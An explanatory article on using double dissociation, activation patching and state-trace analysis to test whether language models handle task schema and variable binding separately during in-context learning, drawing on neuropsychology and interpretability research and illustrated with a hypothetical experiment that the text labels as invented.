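# Double dissociation as a test of whether language models separate task schema from variable binding

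## What do "task schema" and "binding" mean, and how can they be changed inside a model?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). A prompt might give two demonstrations, "Tim → tennis" and "Anna → golf", and end with the query "Tim →", for which the right answer is "tennis". The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the last token of the prompt, which is called the query position.

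If the model answers "pizza", it gives the wrong kind of answer, a food where the demonstrations call for a sport. If it answers "golf", the kind is right and the word comes from the prompt, but it is Anna's sport. These look like different errors, but whether different mechanisms inside the model cause them is an empirical question. One way to investigate it is to look for a double dissociation, a concept from neuropsychology in which one intervention disrupts the first function and spares the second, while another does the reverse.

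The task schema is the abstract type of the task, here "name to sport", regardless of which names and sports appear. Binding is the link that the prompt sets up between a particular item and its partner, such as Tim and tennis. *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025), a single-author preprint, introduced this pairing of terms and defines them in much the same way. A schema error also lowers the binding score, because a model that answers "pizza" has failed to give Tim's sport, but a model that answers "golf" still has the right schema. Answering "hockey", a sport that appears nowhere in the prompt, would be consistent with having the right schema and no binding at all.

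### Where the distinction comes from

Before anyone used this pair of terms, researchers disagreed about what demonstrations do for a model. Some thought they only help it identify a task it already learned in training, while others thought the model learns something new from them. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) argued in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* that both happen, and named the two abilities.

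Task recognition, in their sense, is what a model can do from the demonstration inputs and the demonstration labels taken as two separate heaps, with no information about which label goes with which input. If the inputs are $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$, a model that only recognises the task satisfies

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

so that shuffling the labels leaves its prediction where it was. Film reviews in one heap and the words "positive" and "negative" in the other are enough to identify sentiment classification, and the model can then fall back on its prior, the probability it gives an answer before it sees any demonstrations. Task learning is the ability to pick up a new mapping from inputs to labels, and for this the correct pairs are crucial.

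To pull the two apart, Pan and colleagues altered the labels. They took 16 classification datasets (sentiment, toxicity, inference and paraphrase, topic and stance) and three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, and ran each under three conditions:

- true labels, which allow both abilities to work;
- labels drawn at random from the usual set, which leave only recognition;
- abstract labels such as digits, in a prompt stripped of any description of the task, which leave only learning.

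In the abstract condition they redrew the assignment of digits to classes for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to lean towards "negative".

With random labels, models of every size did better than chance. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations, and the smallest OPT model by about 5. Larger models and longer prompts barely changed these margins. In the abstract condition, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, and extra demonstrations did not help them, while large models' accuracy rose steeply with both model size and number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their own accuracy on true labels. LLaMA-65B showed the same trend but did not reach its true-label accuracy. The rise was less steep on harder tasks such as natural language inference (deciding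 whether one sentence follows from another).

Recognition and learning respond so differently to scale that they are probably separate abilities. But this evidence is only behavioural, so it doesn't show where in the network either ability sits. Pan and colleagues also conceded that what they call learning might be a more advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the demonstrations to a concept from training. Even if the abilities are separate, they may not be independent. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

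Another source of the word "schema" is *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues, 2023). The paper reproduced several features of in-context learning in a sequence model that is not a transformer and whose workings are much easier to inspect. This model, a clone-structured causal graph, is related to the hidden Markov model. It represents a sequence as a path through hidden states, each of which emits one fixed token. Several hidden states can emit the same token, so "bank" in "river bank" and "bank" in "bank robber" occupy different states. A transition table holds the probabilities of moving from state to state, and an emission table holds the token that each state produces. The states are also grouped into slots, and all the states in a slot must emit the same token.

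In this system, a schema is the transition table, and rebinding means keeping the transitions and the slots while changing the emissions. For each position in the prompt, the algorithm computes how probable each token is given all the other tokens. If the model confidently predicts the token that is there, the state becomes an anchor and stays unchanged. If it confidently predicts a different token, the state becomes a candidate for rebinding. The algorithm then re-estimates the emissions for the candidates only. A model that has learned to reverse the list A, B, C, D, E can thus use the brackets around a new list as anchors and put K, M, N, P and R into the five slots.

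Swaminathan and colleagues trained such models on 13 list and matrix operations and tested them on tokens absent from the training data. Models with enough hidden states could infer an operation from one example and apply it to a new input. Without rebinding, even a complete example did not lead to the right operation. In a prompt that demonstrated list reversal, the brackets and separators narrowed the choice to three schemas (reversal, a shift forwards and a shift backwards), and the model identified the right one only by trying to fill the slots of all three. The choice of schema therefore depended on how well the bindings fitted, even though schema and binding were stored in separate tables. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that transformers do something similar, but they report no experiment on a transformer's internals.

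### Terms that overlap only in part

Kim presents task schema and binding as aligned with the division that Pan and colleagues drew, and as close to schema learning and rebinding. It is fair to call these ideas related, but it becomes a problem when someone uses a result about one pair of terms as evidence about another.

Binding in the strict sense concerns arbitrary pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the sentence "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" and asks who loves pie. No rule connects Ann to pie, so a model can answer only by retrieving the pair from the text. (How a neural network could bind arbitrary items was already a central dispute about connectionist models of the mind in the 1980s.) Task learning, by contrast, concerns a rule that must extend to inputs outside the prompt. For example, a model that has inferred from its demonstrations that favourable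 reviews get "1" must apply this rule to a new review.

| Term | What the model takes from the prompt | A query that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Task schema (Kim) | The type of task, "name to sport" | A new name, for which any sport will do |
| Task recognition (Pan and colleagues) | The set of possible answers, "positive" and "negative" | A new review, which the model labels from its prior |
| Task learning (Pan and colleagues) | A general rule from inputs to answers, such as "favourable reviews get 1" | A new review, under labels with no meaning of their own |
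| Binding (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | An arbitrary pair, such as Ann and pie | An item that the prompt has already paired |

Task schema and task recognition are similar, since both concern which answers are eligible. Binding and task learning differ more, as the random-label experiment shows. A film review has a correct label independent of the prompt, so an experimenter can pair reviews with random labels and see what the model can still do. Only the prompt determines which sport Tim or Anna plays, so swapping the sports produces another valid prompt, in which Tim plays golf. An experiment that disables task learning on sentiment data is therefore informative about binding only if the model uses the same mechanism for both, which would have to be shown separately.

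The older "schema" of Swaminathan and colleagues also only partly matches "task schema". A template for reversing a list specifies where each slot's content appears in the output, so it already includes much of the rule from input to output, whereas "name to sport" specifies only the kinds of input and output.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which developed this description of the architecture, compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect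 one another through it.

Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, a small network in its own right). An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a set of weights over the positions up to and including the current one, takes a weighted mixture of what it finds there, and adds the result to the current stream. It cannot draw on later positions. The MLP layer transforms the vector at one position without looking at any other. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, write the whole update in one line. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

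$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{i,k}^l + m_i^l$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a_{i,k}^l$ the output of the $k$-th attention head and $m_i^l$ the output of the MLP layer. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the query position into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

In the prompt about Tim and Anna, the vector at the query position initially represents little more than the arrow token. Information about "Tim" or "tennis" can reach that position only through an attention head at some layer, so binding must involve attention. An MLP layer can only transform information already at the position, though by the late layers that may be a lot. MLP layers are also less well understood. Elhage and colleagues studied models of at most two layers and left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

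### Three ways to intervene

Activation patching replaces an internal activation (any of the vectors above) in one run with the activation from another run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a tool that brings the technique to non-experts, illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The model runs once on each prompt, and the experimenter saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, the donor. The model then runs again on the Colosseum prompt, the recipient, with one saved activation in place of its own. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts.

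Activation patching can only reveal components that process what differs between the donor prompt and the original. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an English sentence about the Colosseum. A donor sentence about the Louvre picks out the components that deal with the landmark, while an Italian donor sentence about the Colosseum picks out those that deal with language. The choice of donor matters in the same way for schema and binding. A donor prompt with "Tim → golf" and "Anna → tennis" contains the same words as the original and changes only who goes with what. A donor prompt that pairs names with foods changes the type of task, but it unavoidably changes every pair too.

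The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying an activation from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into an intact run tests whether the original is necessary. Neither result implies the other. If an answer requires two components together, corrupting either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component can produce the answer alone, restoring one is sufficient, and corrupting only one leaves the answer intact.

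The effect of a patch also depends on how much it replaces. Patching the output of an MLP layer replaces one term in the sum above, while patching the residual stream at the query position replaces the whole sum up to that layer. The residual stream patch therefore carries over everything that heads and MLP layers have added so far, including schema and binding.

Ablation removes a component's output, by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset, and can show which behaviours fail without that component. It is less precise than patching, because a component's output may carry several kinds of information and ablation removes them all. A missing effect is also hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which are mostly inactive until an ablation disables another head and then take over part of its function. In one study they cite, this compensation made up about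 70 per cent of the loss. An experimenter who saw only the remaining drop would underestimate the ablated head's contribution.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and can show that the direction is sufficient to change the output. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a common way to compute the vector, which is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and take the difference. The experimenter then scales this vector and adds it to the residual stream, and the remaining layers process the altered state. The same vector can have different effects in different prompts, because the outcome depends on the state it is added to and on what the later layers do with the sum. Other interventions are needed to test whether the model uses the direction without steering, since a vector may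 push the model towards sports even if the model doesn't use that direction when it works out Tim's sport unaided.

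## What pattern of results counts as a double dissociation?

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, in a discussion of what brain injuries reveal about the functions of the injured area. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, and Teuber asked how one could show that this effect is specific to vision. As the philosopher Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010), Teuber did not think it would be enough to show that the same patients performed normally when tested by touch. Sight and touch might both depend on the temporal lobes, with sight merely more vulnerable to damage there.

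Teuber therefore asked for another patient, with damage elsewhere, who does badly by touch and normally by sight. A double dissociation requires two patients with different injuries and opposite patterns of results. One patient who fails one task and passes the other shows only a single dissociation.

A classic pair of cases comes from research on memory. Surgeons had removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. He could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which is normal for short-term memory, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. The leading theory of the 1960s could explain this. It held that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more. On this theory, HM had lost only what long-term memory needs in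 addition.

KF, a man with damage to the left parietal lobe after a severe head injury, was the reverse case, which should not exist on that theory. He could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new material at a normal rate. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this reading of the case to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that it was theoretically impossible. Together, the two patients moved opinion towards a theory in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the short-term store.

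| Patient and injury | Short-term memory (repeating digits) | Long-term memory (learning new material) |
|---|---|---|
| HM, medial temporal lobes | Spared | Impaired |
| KF, left parietal lobe | Impaired | Spared |

Later neuropsychologists mostly dropped Teuber's condition that the injuries be in different places, because they wanted to learn what the mind's components are, not where they are located. They had to assume that both patients' minds had the same components before the injuries. Experiments on a language model don't need that assumption, because both interventions act on the same weights. In the table, the interventions replace the patients, and schema and binding replace the two kinds of memory.

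### Why a single dissociation is weak

Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are harder to read. He called such a result a resource artefact.

Suppose, for example, that a single mechanism supports two tasks and that a fraction $r$ of it still works. Suppose also that accuracy is $\min(1, 2r)$ on the easy task and $r$ on the hard task.

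| Resource left, $r$ | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% |

At $r = 0.5$, half the mechanism is gone, the easy task appears unaffected, and accuracy on the hard task has fallen by half. This is a textbook single dissociation, even though there is only one mechanism.

No value of $r$ gives the opposite pattern. Both 1 and $2r$ are at least as large as $r$ throughout the range, so performance on the hard task can never exceed performance on the easy one. Teuber wanted the second patient because someone who passed the hard task and failed the easy one would refute this account.

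Schema and binding are in a similar position if the experimenter uses the simplest scoring, in which a schema error also counts as a binding error. The binding score then can't exceed the schema score, whatever the mechanisms are. This makes it easy to find an intervention that lowers binding and spares schema, but impossible to find one that lowers schema and spares binding. To test for the second result, the experimenter needs a binding score that a model can pass while failing on schema.

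### Comparing patients as well as tasks

Shallice showed that opposite differences between two patients do not prove that there are two mechanisms. Patient A can be better at task I than at task II, and patient B better at task II than at task I, when both have damage to the same single mechanism. Suppose accuracy on task II is again $r$, and accuracy on task I is $3r - 1$, held between 0 and 1, so that it withstands mild damage but collapses under severe damage. Patient A has $r = 0.7$ and scores 100% on task I and 70% on task II. Patient B has $r = 0.4$ and scores 20% on task I and 40% on task II.

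If patient B does worse than patient A on both tasks, a single resource could explain the results, because B may have less of it. As long as more of the resource never harms performance, a single resource cannot explain a reversal, where A does better than B on task I and B does better than A on task II. If A does better on task I, A must have more of the resource, and so must do at least as well as B on task II. A double dissociation with crossover combines this reversal with a difference within each patient, so that each is better at a different task. Davies argues that the comparison between patients is what matters.

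Researchers have more often required each patient's better score to be in the normal range and the worse score below it, which makes the dissociation "classical". But with a cut-off at 80%, a score of 81% counts as spared and a score of 79% as impaired, though the difference may be noise. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, therefore also required a statistically significant difference between a patient's scores on the two tasks. In a simulation, their criteria seldom misclassified healthy controls as having a dissociation. However, one patient's scores on the two tasks can differ significantly even if two patients' scores on the same task do not, and in that case the resource artefact is still possible.

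### Success rates, ceilings and scales

A double dissociation requires two interventions that each change one behavior and leave the other mostly unchanged, so both behaviors must be measured under both interventions. Suppose patching one set of activations, X, makes the model switch to another kind of answer on 90% of prompts, and patching a different set, Y, makes it switch to the wrong partner on 70%. These results fill only two of the four cells in the table. The other two are how often X changes the pairing and how often Y changes the kind of answer. If those rates are 4% and 5%, the patches are selective. If they are 88% and 85%, each patch usually disrupts both behaviors, even though the 90% and 70% success rates are the same.

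A score of 90% on one measure can't be compared directly with 70% on the other, because the measures have different baselines. In the prompt about Tim and Anna, a model that picks at random between the two sports mentioned will be right about Tim half the time. A model that picks a word at random from its vocabulary will almost never name a sport. A score of 50% is therefore no better than chance for choosing Tim's sport, but well above chance for naming any sport.

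The upper and lower limits of a scale can make a task appear spared. In the table of values for $r$, the easy task stays at 100% while half the resource disappears, because its score is at the ceiling. Similarly, a task on which the model already scores zero cannot get worse. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) note in *State-Trace Analysis* that such limits can also hide real differences, making two processes look like one.

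Between the limits, the choice of units matters. If an intervention lowers accuracy on one task from 99% to 95% and on another from 60% to 50%, the second task has the larger drop in percentage points, 10 against 4. But the first has the larger proportional increase in errors, which rise fivefold, from 1% to 5%, while the second task's errors rise by only a quarter. Neither unit is the true one. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, argues that it would be unwise to assume that any measure is linearly related to the process underneath it. His example is perceived pitch, which is roughly logarithmic in frequency. Whether one task is impaired "more" than another can thus depend on the units, but whether A beats B on task I and B beats A on task II does not, because stretching or squeezing a scale preserves the order of the scores on it.

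The word "spared" is also a problem, because an experiment can show that an intervention has an effect but not that the effect is exactly zero. Yeates and colleagues take this point from the psychologist John Dunn. A measured effect of 4% with wide error bars is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. Crossover eases this difficulty because it requires showing that two differences exist, rather than that two effects are zero.

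### Reversed association

Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but others soon objected that it proves nothing in the strict sense. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) made the most thorough objection in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*. They argued that one can devise a single process that mimics a double dissociation just as well as a single dissociation. They also argued that the usual reasoning depends on selective influence, roughly the assumption that a manipulation affects only one process. They thought hardly any psychologist still believed this assumption.

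A single process can produce the double pattern if, contrary to the assumption in the argument about $r$, more of the resource sometimes hurts. Consider a memory test in which people see a list of words and must later accept the old words and reject new ones. Let the single process be a person's readiness to answer "old". Someone with a good memory and moderate readiness scores 100% on both parts. If an injury makes one patient too ready, that patient still accepts every old word but rejects only half the new ones. Another patient, whose injury has the opposite effect, rejects every new word but accepts only half the old ones. All four cells of the table are as Teuber required, including the crossover, yet the patients differ only in their readiness to answer "old". Henson makes the general point that opposite effects on two measures are no evidence against a single module if one measure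 rises with the module's output and the other falls.

Dunn and Kirsner proposed to look for a stronger pattern, which they called reversed association. It consists of two findings. Between some pair of conditions, both scores move in the same direction. Between some other pair, they move in opposite directions. Suppose that one process with efficiency $p$ determines both scores,

$$t_1 = g_1(p), \qquad t_2 = g_2(p)$$

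and that each function is monotonic, meaning that it only ever rises or only ever falls. If both rise or both fall, the two scores always move together. If one rises and the other falls, they always move apart. Under a single process they cannot do the one in some conditions and the other elsewhere.

In the memory test, the three results so far (healthy, too ready, not ready enough) include no pair in which both scores fall from one result to the other, so they are not yet a reversed association. Applying both disturbances at once could produce one. If they affect separate mechanisms, both mechanisms would fail and the scores would be 50% and 50%, lower than the healthy result on both measures. The disturbances would instead cancel if they pushed a single dial in opposite directions, returning both scores to near 100%.

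Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), published in *Cortex*, drew several replies. The most useful mathematically is Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* (2003). Kadlec and van Rooij accept that a reversed association is enough to reject a single process with monotonic effects. But they use a counterexample to refute Dunn and Kirsner's 1988 claim that a reversed association can arise only if the underlying processes are functionally independent, meaning that the efficiency of one does not determine the efficiency of the other.

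Their example has two processes, with efficiencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a task whose score is the sum of the two, so that it rises with each. The processes are not independent, because $p_2$ is equal to $-p_1^2$ and falls as $p_1$ rises. The score is then

$$t_1 = p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2$$

which climbs until $p_1$ reaches 0.5 and declines after that. (They also stipulate that efficiencies are never negative, which this $p_2$ violates, but adding a constant to it repairs the example and changes nothing else.) Now add a task that depends on $p_1$ alone. As $p_1$ goes from 0.1 to 0.5, both scores improve. As it goes from 0.5 to 0.8, one improves and the other gets worse. That is a reversed association, although every function in the example is monotonic and one process rigidly determines the other.

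If effects are monotonic, a reversed association shows that there is more than one process, but not that the processes can vary independently. Kadlec and van Rooij go through seven kinds of model under increasingly strict assumptions, and the pattern implies independence only under the strictest. That assumption requires both scores to rise with each process, and each process to rise with the other if they are linked at all (or all of these relations to fall). But a plain crossover is then enough to reject a single process, so a reversed association isn't needed for that. If a language model's layers trade schema off against binding, so that a stronger signal about the kind of answer weakens the signal about the pairing, a reversed association could appear even though the two can't be adjusted independently.

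Davies thinks critics have attacked a position few neuropsychologists held. He remarks that nobody writes papers called "What does data prove?", because no science has evidence that entails its theories. On his account, a double dissociation supports separate components if they explain it better than the available alternatives. This seems right, but it means the experimenter has to specify the alternatives, which should include a single underlying factor and a trade-off between two processes.

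### State-trace analysis

The same reasoning can take the form of a graph. State-trace analysis, which the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, plots the score on one measure against the score on the other, with one point for each condition. The analyst then asks whether a single monotonic curve passes through all the points, within error. If one underlying quantity $\theta$ determines both scores, and $g_1$ has an inverse, then

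$$t_2 = g_2\left(g_1^{-1}(t_1)\right)$$

and the points must fall on one curve, which is monotonic if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are. The shared resource $r$ gives such a curve. With the easy task on the horizontal axis, it rises in a straight line to the point (100%, 50%), where the easy task reaches its ceiling, and then goes straight up to (100%, 100%).

Such a plot makes two of the earlier difficulties less serious. Rescaling either axis changes the shape of a rising curve but cannot make it fall, so the choice of units matters much less. The analyst also does not need to show that any effect is zero. However, Ashby and Bamber (2022) point out in *State trace analysis* that a monotonic plot rules out a double dissociation but does not show whether the data contain a single one. The curve for $r$ shows why, since it includes the point where the easy task is perfect and the hard task is at half.

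Many recent users of the method treat any plot that is not a single monotonic curve as evidence of more than one underlying quantity. Ashby and Bamber object that plausible theories with one varying quantity produce curves that rise and then fall. Their example is a well-known model of how people sort objects into categories, in which a person divides attention between two features, such as length and angle. In one task only length matters, so performance improves steadily with the share of attention that length receives. In another task both features matter equally, so performance improves up to an even split and then declines. Varying this one share traces a single humped curve, and points on either side of the hump form a reversed association. Telling a humped curve from two separate curves requires enough conditions to be sure that no missing points would join them, and most experiments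 have few.

Yeates and colleagues tried the method on systems whose workings they knew completely. They trained simple recurrent networks, small neural networks that feed their previous internal state back in as input, to predict sequences of two symbols. In some networks' training sequences, the third symbol of each triplet matched the first, and in others' it differed from the first. Each network's score was how much better it did on trials that followed its rule than control networks trained on random sequences. Besides the training sequence, they varied only the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move after each error. They used rates of 0.15 and 0.4, and plotted performance on one rule against performance on the other at seven stages of training.

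The two learning rates gave two distinct curves, although the researchers had expected only one, since a faster learner should pass through the same stages sooner. Adding the learning rate to a regression of one score on the other raised the variance explained from 94.6% to 98.1%, a small but statistically clear improvement. When the researchers reduced the network to a single layer of trainable weights with no feedback and repeated the experiment, the points for both learning rates fell on one line, which explained 99.4% of the variance.

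The recurrent network has no separate systems for matching and mismatching. Its two layers of weights and its feedback loop all contribute to both tasks, and Yeates and colleagues suggest that changing the learning rate alters their relative contributions. The method detected something real, but on a much finer scale than the "systems" psychologists usually hope to find. A transformer has many layers and heads, so two curves on a state-trace plot would be weak evidence that it has separate schema and binding systems.

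Ashby and Bamber reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics. The plot can indicate how many quantities vary across the conditions, but not how many systems those quantities belong to. They show that a one-system model of categorisation and a two-system model can each generate every type of plot: a monotonic curve, a humped curve, a pair of curves, and a scatter of points that fills a region. They also describe a thought experiment about a cannonball whose flight depends on two quantities, such as its launch speed and angle. One observer calls the flight a single process, governed by Newton's laws. Another counts two processes, one that sets the speed and one that sets the direction. A third also counts two, but means the vertical motion, which gravity affects, and the horizontal motion, which it does not. All three can accept the same measurements and equations because they disagree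 about what to call a process.

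## How should a double dissociation experiment on a language model be designed?

An experimenter can distinguish binding errors from schema errors by giving each person in the prompt two items of different kinds. Suppose a prompt states that Tim plays tennis and eats pizza, and that Anna plays golf and eats sushi. Demonstrations with other names show whether the model should answer with a sport or a food, and the prompt ends with "Tim →". If the demonstrations pair names with sports, the right answer is "tennis".

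Each kind of error now produces a different answer. "Pizza" is the wrong kind of thing but is Tim's, so only the schema has changed. "Golf" is the right kind of thing but is Anna's, so only the binding has changed. If the answer is "sushi," both have changed. This example and its results below are invented.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Select prompts that the model answers correctly in all four versions (Tim's sport, Tim's food, Anna's sport, Anna's food). Vary which person and which kind of item comes first.
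2. Split the prompts into a search set and a test set that share no names, items or wording.
3. On the search set, look for a schema site, where a patch changes the kind of answer, and a binding site, where a patch changes the person. A site is a chosen set of layers, token positions or attention heads.
4. Fix the two sites, the strength of each patch and the scoring rule before running the test set.
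5. On the test set, apply each patch separately and measure both functions each time.
6. Repeat this at several strengths, and with control patches that should change nothing.
7. Report all four cells with their margins of error, along with the share of answers that fit no category.

### The donor prompt

The donor should differ from the recipient in both schema and binding. In this example donor, Omar plays rugby and eats pasta, Eva plays hockey and eats curry, the demonstrations pair names with foods, and the query is about Eva, so the answer is "curry". Both patches copy activations from this run, the schema patch at the schema site and the binding patch at the binding site. If the schema site carries only the kind of answer, its patch changes the recipient's answer from "tennis" to "pizza". If the binding site carries only the person's place in the list, its patch changes "tennis" to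 "golf".

Using two donors, one that differs only in kind and one that differs only in person, would make a double dissociation almost inevitable. Suppose the experimenter replaces the entire residual stream at the query position in a middle layer. With a donor that asks for Omar's food, the answer can become "pizza" but is unlikely to become "golf", because both prompts ask about the first person listed. With a donor that asks for Eva's sport, the answer can become "golf" but is unlikely to become "pizza", because both prompts ask for a sport. All four cells would match a double dissociation, even though both patches replaced the same vector. Donors with a single difference are useful for finding candidate sites, but the test itself needs a donor that differs in both kind and person, so that each patch could change the wrong one.

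The donor has different people and items so that copying its answer produces a distinct outcome. If its answer were also "pizza", a patch could produce "pizza" by carrying over the finished word without changing the schema. Here copying produces "curry", which appears nowhere in the recipient. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same check in their work on binding, with a donor whose answer was "cod" and a recipient that did not contain the word. Patching the query position just before the model retrieves its answer did not make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier patch carried a pointer that the recipient could not resolve, while the later patch carried the finished answer. An experimenter can find this boundary on the search set by moving the patch up layer by layer until "curry" appears, and then patch only below that layer.

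New names also have a drawback, because the binding patch may fail even if the site holds binding information. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models retrieve an item by its group's position in the list, by the name it goes with, or by a direct pointer to the item. Only the position can transfer to a recipient with different names, because the recipient has a second person but no Eva. A second donor should therefore reuse Anna and Tim, in reverse order and with new items, and ask for Anna's food. A pointer to the first person then leads to Tim in the recipient, a pointer to the name leads to Anna, and copying still gives an item that the recipient lacks.

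Even the answer "golf" has two possible explanations. The patch may have changed the stored pairs, so that golf now goes with Tim, or it may have left the pairs alone and redirected the query to Anna. The experimenter can distinguish these by applying the same patch to a recipient prompt that asks about Anna. The answer becomes "tennis" if the pairs have swapped, but stays "golf" if the patch only points the query to the second person named.

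A third donor should ask for Omar's sport, so that it matches the recipient in both kind and position. Patches from it should leave the answer "tennis" unchanged. If they don't, the change of words alone is disrupting the model. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, controlled for words more strictly. They trained transformers on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB, and paired prompts that followed different patterns but had the same token at the patched position. Because the token's identity never changed, the effect of a patch there had to come from its role in the pattern.

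### The four cells

Suppose each patch runs on 100 test prompts, with these results. (Tim, Anna and their items stand for whatever names and items each prompt uses.)

| | tennis | pizza | golf | sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema patch | 12 | 80 | 3 | 5 |
| Binding patch | 14 | 4 | 76 | 6 |

The kind of answer has switched if the model says "pizza" or "sushi", and the person has switched if it says "golf" or "sushi".

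| | Kind of answer switched | Person switched |
|---|---|---|
| Schema patch | 80 + 5 = 85% | 3 + 5 = 8% |
| Binding patch | 4 + 6 = 10% | 76 + 6 = 82% |
| Contrast | 85 − 10 = 75 points | 82 − 8 = 74 points |

Each contrast compares the two patches on the same measure. Both contrasts must be positive, because a schema patch that was merely a stronger version of the binding patch would also switch the person more often. With rates of 85% and 90% for the schema patch, for example, the contrasts would be 75 and −8. The experimenter should report them separately, because their average, about 33, would hide the negative contrast.

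With 100 independent prompts, each contrast has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so both are clearly above zero. The observed 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, and the observed 10% with about 6% to 17%, so the binding patch might change the kind of answer on as many as one prompt in six.

Real prompts share names, items and wording, so they are not independent and the true margins are wider. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares how much ablations damage language comprehension and production, calculates its margins with a paired bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws test items at random with replacement, keeps each item's scores together, and recalculates the result for each draw. In the Tim and Anna experiment, each draw should take whole groups of related prompts.

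The 82% rate also shows that the patch redirects the model to Anna, because a patch that only erased information about the person would produce "golf" about half the time.

Counting answers misses any change too small to alter the top choice, so the experimenter should also record the logits, the model's raw scores for each token. If $\ell$ is the logit of an answer, then

$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\ell_{\text{pizza}} + \ell_{\text{sushi}}) - (\ell_{\text{tennis}} + \ell_{\text{golf}})\right]$$

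$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\ell_{\text{golf}} + \ell_{\text{sushi}}) - (\ell_{\text{tennis}} + \ell_{\text{pizza}})\right]$$

measure how far the model leans towards food and towards Anna. Raising the logits of both foods by the same amount changes $K$ and leaves $P$ as it was.

Another weakness of switch rates is that "sushi" counts towards both and a nonsense answer counts towards neither. The two rates can therefore rise and fall together across many sites because of the scoring alone. *Reading Without a Reader* withdrew a statistic meant to measure how closely comprehension and production were coupled, because a term shared by the two scores explained it. Publishing the raw counts, with separate columns for "curry" and for all other answers, lets readers check for this.

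### Finding the sites

The search for a schema site should include groups of positions. A patch at a single position may fail only because other positions still hold the original schema. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, classifiers could identify the task from the activations at single positions of Llama-3.2-3B with 100% accuracy, but patching one position never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. Patching all the demonstrations' output tokens together transferred it in up to 96% of cases (50 trials, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%).

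Searching many sites creates a different problem. Suppose 100 candidate sites have no selective effect, and the measured contrast at each has a standard error of 5 points. Noise alone will make the largest contrast about 12 points on average. Picking sites this way also tends to make the effects in the spared cells look smaller than they are. A site that stood out because it switched the person on only 2% of search prompts will probably switch it more often on new ones.

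Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for relevant components, from confirmatory patching, which tests a fixed hypothesis about them. Changing only the names in a sentence frame already used for exploration gives weak confirmation, because the patched site may depend on the frame. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends held-out families of prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

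If the experimenter can't collect a second set of prompts, the statistics must account for the search. *Reading Without a Reader* uses a permutation test based on the largest effect at any site. The test repeatedly shuffles the data so that no site has a real effect, and records the largest effect each time. An effect in the unshuffled data counts only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used the model's weights to choose candidate components before any intervention, and did not revise the list afterwards. They also limited the expected share of false positives among their findings to 5%.

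The schema site and the binding site may overlap, even when they are in different layers. For example, if the schema site is the residual stream at the query position in layer 10 and the binding site is the same position in layer 14, patching the binding site overwrites whatever the schema site contributed there. The experimenter should list the components that both sites share and repeat each patch without them.

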